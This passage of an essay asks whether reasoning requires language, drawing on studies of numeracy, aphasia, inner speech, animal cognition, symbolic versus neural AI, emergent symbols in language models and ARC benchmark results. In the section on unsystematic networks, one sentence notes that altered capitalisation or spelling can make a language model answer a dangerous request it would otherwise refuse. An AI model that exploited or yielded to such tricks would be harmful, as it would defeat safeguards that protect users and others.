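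The Pirahã and Mundurukú, two Amazonian peoples, have no words for large exact numbers. Pitt (2022) reports that when their adults reproduce the number of objects in a set, they are accurate only up to about four and approximate after that. Perhaps they just have little reason to care whether there are seven pebbles or eight. Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011) addressed this possibility in *Number without a language model* by studying homesigners in Nicaragua, deaf adults who had never learned a conventional language and had made up their own gestures. Gizmodo's *Without language numbers make no sense* describes how four of these adults, who held jobs and used money, retold picture stories in which numbers mattered, such as one about 10 sheep in a pen. They too were exact with small numbers and only approximate with larger ones. Hyde reports that children can tell larger sets apart only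 roughly before they learn to count in words, but can reliably produce or identify a set of a given number afterwards.

The homesigners may have needed a way of counting more than they needed a language. A shepherd who cuts a notch in a stick for each sheep can tell that one is missing without knowing any number words. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that "9" can represent the same number as "nine", and that people can calculate with such symbols without engaging the language network. Most children learn to count as part of learning to talk, so in practice they get exact numbers from language. A computer doesn't need language for this, because its designers can build exact numbers into it.

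Adults who lose their language also tend to get worse with exact numbers. Duricy, Durisko and Fiez (2025), in *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*, tested 104 people who had survived left-hemisphere strokes. People with worse aphasia were worse with exact numbers, but no worse at judging which of two clouds had more dots. This seems to conflict with the results from Varley's three men. But two of the exact-number tests had people point to a number the examiner read out and write numbers from dictation, which is hard for anyone who has trouble understanding speech. The tests also included sums, but mostly simple ones. Duricy and colleagues suggest that the choice of tasks explains much of the disagreement.

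Losing language doesn't explain every problem with numbers either. *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders* describes a study of 14 people with a disease that gradually impairs language. They did worse on number tasks than 28 healthy people, even after the researchers controlled for language performance.

### Names and inner speech

Researchers can add language to a task or remove it and see how healthy people's performance changes. Lupyan and colleagues report that people learn new categories more easily when the categories have names, even when the training is otherwise the same. Suppose two people learn to sort drawings of imaginary creatures into two groups, and both are told after each try whether they were right. If one of them also hears that the creatures in one group are called "leebs", that person will tend to learn faster, though the name gives no information about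 what leebs look like. Categories are also easier to learn when their parts are easy to name.

A name may help reasoning by directing attention to the relevant feature. Fedorenko and colleagues describe studies in which children reasoned better about relative size after someone called the larger object "daddy" and the smaller one "baby".

Interfering with language can make such tasks harder. According to Lupyan and colleagues, people are worse at learning rules and at attending to one feature of an object when they have to use language for something else at the same time. In one of Baldo's experiments, healthy people did worse at card sorting while they repeated "na na na", and Baldo and colleagues say that tapping a rhythm disrupts such tasks much less. Repeating a syllable leaves grammar and word meanings mostly free but makes talking to oneself hard. So inner speech may help people remember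 what they are doing, as when someone who keeps muttering "colour, colour" is less likely to start sorting by shape.

Inner speech can be a useful reminder without being necessary for reasoning, and it doesn't help everyone. Baldo and colleagues cite research in which it helped European Americans with nonverbal reasoning but could hinder East Asian Americans on certain tasks. They describe using inner speech to reason as a learned habit that varies from person to person.

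### Using language now and having learned with it

Suppose a woman learns to drive from an instructor who tells her when to change gear. At first she repeats the instructions to herself. Ten years later, she changes gear while talking about what to have for dinner. She used language to learn to drive, even though her brain's language areas would now play no part in changing gear, and she might still be able to drive after a stroke had taken away her speech.

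Lupyan and colleagues make a similar objection to the evidence from brain scans. They think that some parts of language processing become separate from the rest of thinking as people gain expertise, but that people still think with distinctions they learned from words. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that the language network is already separate from the networks for reasoning in young children. They also say that some deaf children can't hear speech and have nobody around them who signs, so they spend years with little or no language, but can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and work out chains of causes. They concede that some aspects of these children's reasoning are delayed.

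Neither reply settles the matter. Researchers have found separate networks in children of about four, but most children have been talking for years by that age. Fedorenko and colleagues say that researchers still don't know how the network changes between six months and three years, because children of that age are so hard to scan. The deaf children are better evidence, since they show that complex reasoning can develop with very little language. But some of them learn a language later, which may help them catch up.

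A woman whom researchers call Chelsea was born deaf in a rural area and had no language or schooling until she was 32, when she got hearing aids. She then learned many words but hardly any grammar. Baldo and colleagues report that she solved all the wallpaper puzzles in Raven's matrices but only 20 per cent of the relational ones. She was consistently bad at arranging pictures to tell a story, but average or better at spotting missing parts and copying patterns with blocks. Her parents, who had left school early, had no such trouble.

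Varley's men also knew words but not grammar, and they were good at arithmetic. So if language explains Chelsea's difficulties, the reason is probably how late she learned it, not her lack of grammar when she took the tests. But she had also missed more than thirty years of school and conversation. Baldo and colleagues think a lack of schooling would have lowered all her scores, but it might well have lowered some more than others, because a person who has never read a comic strip may not know how one is supposed to go.

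Tests of understanding other people's beliefs are hard for deaf children without a sign language but not for most adults with aphasia. Lupyan and colleagues see this as a clearer sign that language plays a role early in development.

An experiment with adults could test whether people use language only to learn a rule or also to apply it. Researchers could teach people a complicated rule for sorting shapes while half of them repeated syllables and the other half tapped a rhythm. Once everyone had mastered the rule, the researchers would test each person with both distractions. If people use language only to learn the rule, repeating syllables should slow learning more than tapping does, but do no more harm than tapping afterwards. If people also use language to apply the rule, repeating syllables should do more harm than tapping at both stages.

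It would be wrong to delay a child's access to language for an experiment, but researchers could follow deaf children who are about to start learning a sign language and compare them with deaf children of the same age who are still waiting. If both groups had the same schooling and the signers' reasoning soon improved much faster, that would be good evidence that language improves reasoning. Lupyan and colleagues suggest comparing neural networks trained with and without language, an experiment that would be easier to control.

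### Reasoning in animals

Wild animals acquire whatever reasoning abilities they have without language. Fedorenko and colleagues list primates, elephants, members of the crow family and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses) as animals that draw inferences and solve problems. Baldo and colleagues think language supports human reasoning, but they also accept that animals reason, citing work on causal reasoning in rats.

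It is harder to tell how an animal reached its answer. To test for planning, an experimenter might teach a raven that a certain stone opens a box of food, take the box away, and later offer the raven a tray of objects that includes the stone. If the raven takes the stone, keeps it overnight and uses it when the box comes back in the morning, it seems to have planned ahead. But the raven may have no idea what will happen tomorrow, and may just like the stone better than the other objects because it has led to food many times before.

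To rule this out, the experimenter needs a second tool that has earned the raven just as much food but works only on a different box. If the raven sees which box will be there in the morning, and picks the right tool even when the box changes, a liking for one tool can't explain its choices. The first few choices matter most, because after many trials the raven could have learned which tool to take when it sees each box.

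The chimpanzees Roskies described could match pairs by relation only if they had learned symbols, which suggests that symbols can help even an animal whose species never developed a language. But symbol training probably also gives a chimpanzee a lot of practice at sitting still, paying attention and doing what experimenters want. The comparison is therefore fair only if the other chimpanzees had as much practice with tasks that don't involve symbols.

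Animals' failures are weaker evidence about whether reasoning requires language. No chimpanzee has learned algebra, but chimpanzees differ from us in many ways besides language, including brain size. Fedorenko and colleagues leave open whether human brains compute in some distinctive way or just have more resources. If the difference is mostly resources, animals' failures are poor evidence about machines, because engineers can give a machine far more memory and computing power without giving it a language.

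## Must an intelligent machine compute with symbols?

A crow that reasons without words might still think in an inner code of symbols. Many early AI researchers thought a machine would need such a code. They wrote symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules to discrete symbols, much as a schoolchild does when rearranging an equation. Neural networks are subsymbolic because their activity is spread over many units, and no single unit has to represent anything a person could name.

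Newell and Simon (1976) claimed in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* that "a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." Such a system contains structures made of symbols, which are physical patterns, and processes that create, change, copy and destroy those structures. A structure designates an object if the system can use the structure to affect the object or to behave in a way that depends on the object. In the robot's rule about sticks, `length(stick)` designates the stick's length because the robot would act differently if the stick were shorter.

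Newell and Simon used "sufficient" to mean that any large enough symbol system could be organised to show general intelligence. They used "necessary" to mean that any generally intelligent system, including a brain, would turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. The symbols could belong to a formal language or an inner code rather than a natural language.

The hypothesis is interesting only if it says that an intelligent system has symbols for the things it is reasoning about, such as sticks or people. It isn't obvious that neural networks have such symbols. They run on digital computers, which store every weight as a string of binary symbols, but those symbols designate the weights. Counting them would make the hypothesis trivially true of neural networks.

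### Robots without an inner model

Rodney Brooks replied in "Elephants Don't Play Chess" (1990) that robots can act well without an inner symbolic description of the world. His slogan was that the world is its own best model. He built robots from simple behaviours, each of which connected sensors fairly directly to motors. Herbert, a robot from his laboratory, collected empty drinks cans from offices. One behaviour drove it towards anything that looked like a table. Another turned it to face any can it detected, which was more likely near a table. When the robot stopped moving, the arm reached out. The behaviours never passed each other messages such as "there is a can on the table". Each reacted to a situation the others had brought about.

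Herbert is a good counterexample to the idea that a robot needs symbols to be useful in a messy office. But Newell and Simon's claim was about general intelligence, which Herbert didn't have. Suppose someone asks a robot to fetch a can tomorrow from whichever room the meeting is in. The robot can't sense tomorrow's can, so it needs an inner state that stands for it. That state might be a pattern of numbers with no separate parts. The question is whether such a pattern would be enough for a system that has to think about many different things.

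### Fodor and Pylyshyn on systematicity

Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that thinking consists of operations on sentences in an inner code. In 1988, he and Zenon Pylyshyn used this idea to argue against neural networks. They said that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, a property they called systematicity. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues similarly write in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) that it would be odd to find a person who understood "dogs chase cats" but not "cats chase dogs".

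Symbols offer an explanation of why people who can think "John loves Mary" always seem able to think "Mary loves John" too. If the first thought has the structure `loves(John, Mary)`, a thinker who can build it already has all the parts needed for `loves(Mary, John)`. This is an example of compositionality, the building of complex thoughts from simpler parts whose arrangement matters. Suppose instead that a neural network has one unit that becomes active for "John loves Mary" and another for "Mary loves John". It could easily have one unit without the other, so its design doesn't explain why people seem to have both abilities.

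A designer could give the network reusable states for John, Mary and loving, along with a way of combining them. Fodor and Pylyshyn would then say that the network merely implements a symbol system, as a silicon chip implements a program. So on their view, neural networks either fail to explain systematicity or explain it only by implementing a symbol system.

According to Griffiths and colleagues, critics have usually replied that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn thought, or that specialised networks are more systematic. The argument also has a gap, because symbols don't guarantee systematicity. A programmer could write a symbolic program that allows John only in the first position. Systematicity comes from a rule that lets any name fill any position, and a network might learn to follow such a rule, or nearly follow it, without anyone building it in.

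### Binding names to roles

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky showed in 1990 how a network could represent who loves whom by arithmetic alone. Suppose each name and role is a vector, a list of numbers. John is (1,0) and Mary is (0,1). The agent, who loves, is (1,0), and the patient, who is loved, is (0,1). We can leave out "loves", since it is the same in both sentences.

If the network just adds the names, it gets (1,0) + (0,1) = (1,1) for both sentences and loses track of who loves whom. Smolensky's method first binds each name to its role with an outer product. This multiplies every number in the name by every number in the role and puts the results in a grid, with a row for each number in the name and a column for each number in the role. The network then adds the grids:

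$$\text{John loves Mary:}\quad \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

$$\text{Mary loves John:}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The two sentences now have different grids. The network identifies who does the loving by multiplying each grid by the agent vector, which here picks out the first column. The result is (1,0), or John, for the first sentence and (0,1), or Mary, for the second.

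With these vectors, each number in the grid stands for one name in one role, so the symbols are in plain view. Other vectors hide them. If the agent is (1,1) and the patient is (1,−1), the grid for "John loves Mary" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

and no single number in it stands for John. The information is still there, because the average of the two columns is (1,0). The same calculation on the grid for "Mary loves John" gives (0,1). McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, explain that a network can always recover the names exactly if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a sum of multiples of the others.

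Smolensky's method shows that numbers spread over many units can represent structured thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn could object that he had only implemented symbols. Smolensky's own view, which McCoy and colleagues call limitivism, is that networks come close to being symbol systems but never quite are, so a purely symbolic theory would get some of their behaviour wrong. However, he had shown only that someone could build such representations by hand, not that an ordinary network would learn anything like them.

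### Lake and Baroni's experiments

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested this with SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands that use only 13 words, including "twice", "and", "after" and "around". A network reads a command such as "jump left" and has to produce the actions, in this case a left turn and a jump. Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and keep a running summary of it. The table gives the best average score on each test.

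| Commands in the test | Best score |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need longer action sequences than any in training | 20.8% |
| New combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" only by itself | 90.3% |
| New combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" only by itself | 1.2% |

In the "jump" test, the networks had seen "walk twice", "run twice" and many other combinations, so a person would have had no trouble with "jump twice". The networks did better with "turn left" because they had already learned from other commands, such as "walk left", to use the left-turn action in longer sequences. They still made strange mistakes. One network carried out "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left".

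The "jump" test may seem unfair because a network that has only seen "jump" alone has little reason to treat it like "walk". Lake and Baroni therefore added some combinations with "jump" to the training. With eight of them, the best network got 38.3 per cent of the remaining combinations right, and with 32 it got 88.4 per cent. It needed many examples to learn what a person would treat as a single rule. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) objects that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalisation. Baroni and another colleague then tried convolutional networks, which process nearby words together. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that these did better, though their errors were still unsystematic.

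Six years after the first SCAN tests, a network passed them. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) used a transformer, the type of network behind most large language models. They added no symbolic machinery, but trained it by meta-learning, in which a network practises on many tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. Each small task had its own made-up grammar. The network received some examples of instructions with their answers, then had to answer a new instruction. Because the meanings of words changed from task to task, it couldn't succeed by memorising them. It had to work out what a word meant from the examples and then combine it with other words.

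Lake and Baroni also gave a task of this kind to 25 people, who studied 14 instructions in an invented language, with coloured circles as answers, and then responded to 10 new instructions. They answered correctly 80.7 per cent of the time, and 72.5 per cent when the answer was longer than any they had studied. When Lake and Baroni sampled the network's answers according to the probabilities it gave them, it scored 82.4 per cent, and 77.8 per cent on the longer answers. When it always gave its most probable answer, the best trained version got everything right. Networks with related training also made errors less than 1 per cent of the time on SCAN's tests of new words and word combinations, including "jump".

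Lake and Baroni deliberately included human-like mistakes in the training, at about the rate people made them, so the close match with people is less impressive than it looks. The perfect score matters more for Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, because it shows that an ordinary network can learn to be systematic. But a program with explicit symbolic rules generated the training tasks, and the SCAN tests covered new words and combinations, not new sentence structures. The network may have needed a great deal of practice on these rule-generated tasks before it could be systematic without symbols of its own.

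### Symbols that nobody programmed

It is also possible that such networks have symbols of their own. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for them inside Llama3-70B, a language model from Meta. They gave it puzzles that follow an ABA rule, such as "lamp river lamp, stone cloud stone, apple train", where the next word should be "apple". Under an ABB rule, the examples would be "lamp river river" and "stone cloud cloud", and the answer would be "train". The words were chosen at random so that associations between them would not help. The model got 95 per cent right.

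Yang and colleagues traced the answers to three groups of attention heads, components that let a transformer use information from one word while it processes another. In the early layers, some heads detect that the last word of an example matches the first and mark it as an A. In the middle layers, other heads use the pattern of As and Bs to predict that the next item will be an A. Heads in the later layers then find the word that A stands for in the current example, "apple", and make it the answer. In programming terms, the model works with variables and then looks up their values.

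To check that the heads work this way, the researchers used pairs of prompts in which the same word had different roles. "Lamp" is an A at the end of "lamp river lamp" but a B at the end of "river lamp lamp". When they copied the relevant activity from one prompt to the other, the model moved towards the other rule's answer. Disabling the most important heads quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. Disabling the least important heads in the same layers had this effect only when almost all the heads were disabled. The variables weren't perfectly abstract, though, because the activity that marked a word as an A also carried some information about which word it was.

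McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues looked for tensor products in several kinds of network. They trained a formula like the one for John and Mary to approximate a network's internal vectors, then replaced the real vectors with the approximations and ran the rest of the network. In ten recurrent networks that had learned to reverse lists of letters, the output stayed correct at least 99.98 per cent of the time. A formula that ignored the order of the letters did badly. They also found tensor product structure in seven large language models.

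The formula let the researchers edit how a model represented its input. While OpenAI's GPT-OSS was working out −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the vector for a 3 in its position in the sum and added the vector for an 8 in the same position. The model then usually answered −34 instead of −14. They could also move "polite" from the tourists to the economists in "The economists stopped the polite tourists". Across 31 types of edit, the model did what the formula predicted 90.3 per cent of the time on average. The researchers had to guess in advance which roles to look for, and they don't claim to know how the model builds these vectors. But the edits should have produced nonsense if the vectors had no such structure.

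In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB puzzles made from arbitrary tokens. They then shifted each network's internal activity from its average for one rule to its average for the other, which should flip the network's answer if it was using an abstract variable. They measured this when a network first reached 95 per cent accuracy. Only 5 per cent of answers flipped with a vocabulary of 100 tokens, but nearly all did with 500 or more. Training on ten rules instead of two raised the figure for 100 tokens to 95 per cent. A plain network without attention heads also reached 100 per cent, so the transformer's design isn't essential.

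Varied data made the networks use variables, while narrow data let them find a shortcut that worked well on familiar puzzles. But when each of the 100 tokens had always played the same role in training, the networks failed once the researchers swapped the roles. The small networks also learned only part of what Yang and colleagues had found in Llama, so data diversity may not explain everything that happens in a large model.

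### Where networks are still unsystematic

Griffiths and colleagues think that neural networks remain less compositional than people, though the gap is smaller than ever before. A change of capitalisation or a spelling mistake can make a language model answer a dangerous request that it would otherwise refuse. Models can also do worse at a task when the right answer is an unusual piece of text, and text-to-image systems have trouble with rare combinations. People aren't perfectly systematic either. Like language models, they are more likely to misjudge whether an argument is valid when its conclusion conflicts with what they know about the world.

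McCoy and colleagues ask why networks with such orderly internal vectors so often fail on new combinations. In one experiment, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" was only ever the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. They tentatively suggest that training may give a network orderly vectors only for the combinations in its training data. Suppose a network has learned a separate vector for each of a thousand word-and-role pairs, and these happen to fit Smolensky's formula. A person who knows the formula could calculate the vector for a new pair, but the network can't if it never learned to do the formula's multiplication.

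Because of this possibility, finding symbolic structure inside a network doesn't show that the network can extend that structure to everything a person could.

### What is left of the dispute

Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum still defend the language of thought in "The best game in town" (2023). They list six features of a language-like code, including separate parts, roles that are independent of what fills them, and logical terms such as "not" and "or". Rather than rely on one decisive argument like Fodor and Pylyshyn's, they argue that these features keep turning up together, in adults' perception and in infants and animals, and that an inner language best explains this. For example, someone who watches a red disc turn green still sees it as the same disc, so the mind seems to record the disc separately from its colour.

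If they are right, creatures without natural language can think in symbols. But the features they list no longer count so clearly against neural networks, since McCoy and colleagues found roles that are independent of their fillers in networks not designed to have them. We also can't tell from finding the same features in a baby whether they are innate or learned, or how exactly its brain follows the rules.

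Some networks have learned their own variables, which is good evidence that engineers don't have to build symbols into a machine, at least for simple rules. The better argument for building them in is that they might reduce the amount of data a machine needs. Griffiths and colleagues report that children learn a language from roughly 10 million to 100 million words, while language models train on trillions and are much less impressive when given only as much as a child. A machine that needed less data would be more intelligent by Chollet's definition, even if it ended up with the same skills.

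A more plausible claim is that symbols must emerge in any machine that becomes generally intelligent. Li and Webb's results give this some support, because the networks that relied on a shortcut failed when familiar tokens changed roles, and a general intelligence has to cope with such changes. But they chose puzzles about abstract roles, so their results don't show that a machine needs variables to recognise faces or catch a ball, or that variables are the only way to deal with unfamiliar problems.

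Griffiths and colleagues suggest that symbols may be most useful for describing the problem a system solves, rather than the steps it takes. The rules of arithmetic describe the answers that both a pocket calculator and a child should give, though the two work very differently. Similarly, logic could describe good reasoning even if no reasoner applies its rules. This may be true of much human thought. But the suggestion seems too weak for GPT-OSS's arithmetic, where the symbolic formula predicted both the answers and what would happen when someone changed the model's internal activity. Still, the formula only approximates the model's vectors. When McCoy and colleagues trained another network to recover complex sentences from GPT-OSS's vectors, it got 71 per cent right from the real vectors and 96 per cent from the formula's approximations of them.

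So whether Newell and Simon were right about necessity depends partly on how exact a symbol has to be. Today's language models are consistent with their hypothesis if approximate symbols count, but if only exact ones do, the models are counterexamples to the extent that they are generally intelligent. Neither answer makes natural language necessary, because Li and Webb's networks developed variables from arbitrary tokens without learning any English. Those networks learned only a few narrow tasks, however, and Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, attributes the much broader abilities of language models to their use of natural language as a symbolic medium for thinking.

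## Has any AI system become general without learning language?

Rothschild thinks language-free systems are generally as narrow as Li and Webb's networks. He treats the development of AI as a huge, unplanned experiment on what language does for thought, and says the clear result so far is that only systems trained extensively on natural language reason well about many different subjects.

### Rothschild's argument

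Rothschild sets a fairly low standard for reasoning across domains. A system meets it if it regularly makes sensible inferences about numbers, places, physical causes and other people's aims, combines these when it needs to, and does more than repeat its training data. He asked ChatGPT what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. It answered that the roll would move towards the lower side and might fall off. ChatGPT overlooked the possibility that the roll was standing on its end, but its answer drew on knowledge of tables, shapes and gravity.

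Rothschild rejects the objection that language models work in only one domain, text, because giving sensible answers takes more than a command of English. To show this, Rothschild imagines a system that has mastered English but reasons terribly. Asked why American states have different birds as mascots, it answers that birds build nests in many states. Networks trained without language can be superb at recognising faces or playing Go, but each is good at only one kind of task. According to Rothschild, a network may need hundreds of hours of practice at a video game that a person picks up quickly.

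His explanation is that language compresses situations. "Your bicycle has been stolen" has 28 characters, or 224 bits at 8 bits each. (Rothschild gives 192, which is correct without the spaces.) Fifteen seconds of poor-quality video of the theft would take about 12 million bits, over 50,000 times as many. The video would also show the thief's face and how the lock broke, but an owner who only wants to know whether to walk home doesn't need those details.

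Compression makes prediction easier. A language model chooses the next piece of text from a fixed list of perhaps a hundred thousand. A black-and-white picture of only 100 by 100 pixels could be any of 2<sup>10,000</sup> pictures, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Most of these are meaningless speckle, and Rothschild notes that the difficulty depends on how probability is spread over the possibilities, not on how many there are. Still, a system that predicts video has to deal with shadows, leaves and passing cars as well as what happens to the bicycle. Unlike chess notation, which is also compact, language can describe almost anything.

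Lupyan and colleagues add that words are discoveries. Few people, if any, could invent number words on their own, but almost everyone can learn them once they exist. A vocabulary contains thousands of distinctions that many people have found useful, and a language model gets them ready-made. The word "stolen" marks one such distinction. A thief cutting through a lock may look just like an owner who has lost the key, so a network trained only on video would have to discover the concept of ownership for itself.

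The bicycle example is weaker evidence for language than it seems, because someone must watch the theft and decide what matters before they can describe it in a short sentence. A network might learn to do the same and store the result in its own code. The sentence's 224 bits are equivalent to seven ordinary 32-bit numbers, and a network could summarise the video in a few dozen numbers and make its predictions from those. Rothschild accepts that networks can learn their own abstractions, but argues that the networks that have had to do so haven't come to reason as broadly as language models. Compression explains why language would help, but only this track record supports the claim that nothing else has worked.

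He also says that language isn't strictly necessary for higher cognitive abilities, and that animals and infants reason about several domains without it. So he claims that language is necessary in practice, at least for now, and he names results that would prove him wrong. One is a language-free system that learns new video and board games about as fast as people do. Another is one that continues videos in ways that show sound reasoning about causes, agents and numbers.

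### Small networks and the ARC puzzles

Chollet's ARC puzzles seem a good place to look for language-free reasoning because they require no language or specialised knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects and small numbers. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). The rule might be to keep the largest shape and delete the others. The solver then applies the rule to a new grid and has two attempts to get every square right. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles in the original set, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97 and 98 per cent. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, is harder, but at least two members of the public solved each of its puzzles.

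Two very small networks did surprisingly well on these puzzles in 2025. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced a network of the same name (HRM), which has 27 million weights and was trained from scratch on about 1,000 examples, with no text. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) simplified it into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 7 million weights. The table gives the scores she reports.

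| System | Number of weights | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network that answers in one step | 27 million | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 (language model) | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (language model) | not public | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 (language model) | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

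TRM keeps three sets of numbers, which represent the puzzle, the current answer and the working. It updates the working several times, uses the result to revise the answer, and then repeats both steps. During training, the algorithm compares the answer with the correct grid after each of up to 16 rounds of improvement, so the network learns to fix its own wrong answers. Jolicoeur-Martineau compares the working to a chain of thought, the text that a language model writes before it answers, but TRM's working contains no words.

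After training on 1,000 hard Sudoku puzzles, one version of TRM solved 87.4 per cent of new ones, while DeepSeek R1 and two other language models solved none. So a machine can solve hard problems that need many steps of reasoning without learning any language.

TRM isn't general, though, so it isn't a counterexample to Rothschild. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate networks for Sudoku, mazes and ARC, and the version that did best on Sudoku solved no mazes even when trained on them. *CosmicFish-HRM* (2026) likewise describes the original HRM as a task-specific reasoning engine.

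TRM also needed more help with ARC than the small number of examples suggests. It trained on about 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, with the colours swapped or the grid turned, flipped or shifted. The network learns from these copies that such changes don't affect the rule, which a person would have to notice unaided. Each copy also has its own label, a list of numbers that the network learns during training, and TRM's final answer is the one it gives most often across the copies. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) examines how much of the score reflects general reasoning and how much comes from these labels and the extra computation. Chollet and colleagues class HRM and TRM with methods that do their puzzle-specific training at test time. These networks have to adjust their weights to fit a puzzle's examples before they can answer, whereas a person can answer after looking at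 three examples.

A still smaller system, CompressARC, learns only from the puzzle it is solving. Its 76,000 weights start out random, and it takes about 20 minutes per puzzle to search for the shortest description of the examples that also fills in the missing grid. It solved 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. AIXI also favours short programs, but no computer could run it. CompressARC is good evidence that some abstract reasoning needs neither language nor much experience, but it carries nothing it learns from one puzzle to the next.

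Language models have since scored far higher than the small networks. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Familiarity with ARC may have raised these scores. Chollet and colleagues noticed that a version of Google's Gemini 3 correctly took 3 to mean green and 6 to mean magenta, although their instructions never mentioned ARC or its colours, so it had probably seen a lot of ARC data in training. They can't tell how much this data helped.

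### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 comes much closer to Rothschild's test with new games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. In one early game, the player carries a symbol around a map and has to transform it to match another. *Schema* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, and that later levels of a game combine its rules in harder ways.

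The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people playing for the first time. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) divides the human number of actions by the player's and squares the result. If the human standard for a level is 20 actions, an agent that takes 40 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 200 scores 1 per cent. An agent that tries everything until something works will therefore score badly even if it finishes the level.

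Language-free agents did well in a small trial of the benchmark in 2025. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) gives results on three hidden games for agents including these five.

| Agent | Uses a language model? | Levels completed | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | No | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Fluxonian | Yes | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
| Blind Squirrel | No | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
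| Play Zero Agent | Yes | 5 | 7,226 | 4.37% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | No | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |

StochasticGoose, the winner, used a convolutional network to predict which actions would change the picture, and tried those more often. In one public game, it made nearly 350 useless clicks before it learned what it could click on. Blind Squirrel built a map of the situations it had met and dropped actions that changed nothing or led back to an earlier situation. Both explored more cleverly than an agent that acts at random, but much more slowly than people. StochasticGoose took about 85,000 actions per game. ARC Prize's charts of people playing the public games stop at 600 actions, though some people needed more. ARC Prize also admitted that random search could beat some of the games.

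The full benchmark was much harder for language models at first. When it came out in March 2026, the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent by ARC Prize's revised figures. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports 1.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with another harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The preview used fewer games and provisional human data, so these figures are not directly comparable with StochasticGoose's 12.58 per cent.

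Rothschild wrote in 2025 that no AI system could learn a new video game as fast as a person. GPT-6 Astra has since come much closer, at least in simple games. But it is a language model, so this supports his view that the systems that become general are the ones trained on language.

Tufa Labs's later switch to a language model, after winning without language with StochasticGoose, also supports him. By June 2026, the team was leading ARC Prize's open competition with a new agent called the Duck, in which a language model plays by writing and running Python code. The team found that tools it had built by hand made the model play worse. ARC Prize reports that the second- and third-placed entries also used language models.

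The results don't show that language models learn every new game well. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, so the company could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5's gain over its predecessor was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one familiar kind of game before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

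It is also unclear how much the language models think in words while they play. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent when the harness discarded its reasoning after each action, and 38.3 per cent in OpenAI's own test, which kept the reasoning and summarised older material. (OpenAI describes the gain from these settings as a tripling, so the two figures probably come from different sets of games.) Written reasoning may have helped because it was in words, or because any form of memory would have helped. TRM carries its working forward as numbers, and a game-playing network might do the same. Opus 5 translated some of the games into algebra, which is a formal language.

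### Video models

A system that predicts video might seem to offer a cleaner test, because video shows how things move and how people behave without describing them in words. If a model is given a clip of a glass rolling towards the edge of a table and continues it with the glass falling and breaking, the model seems to have reasoned about cause and effect.

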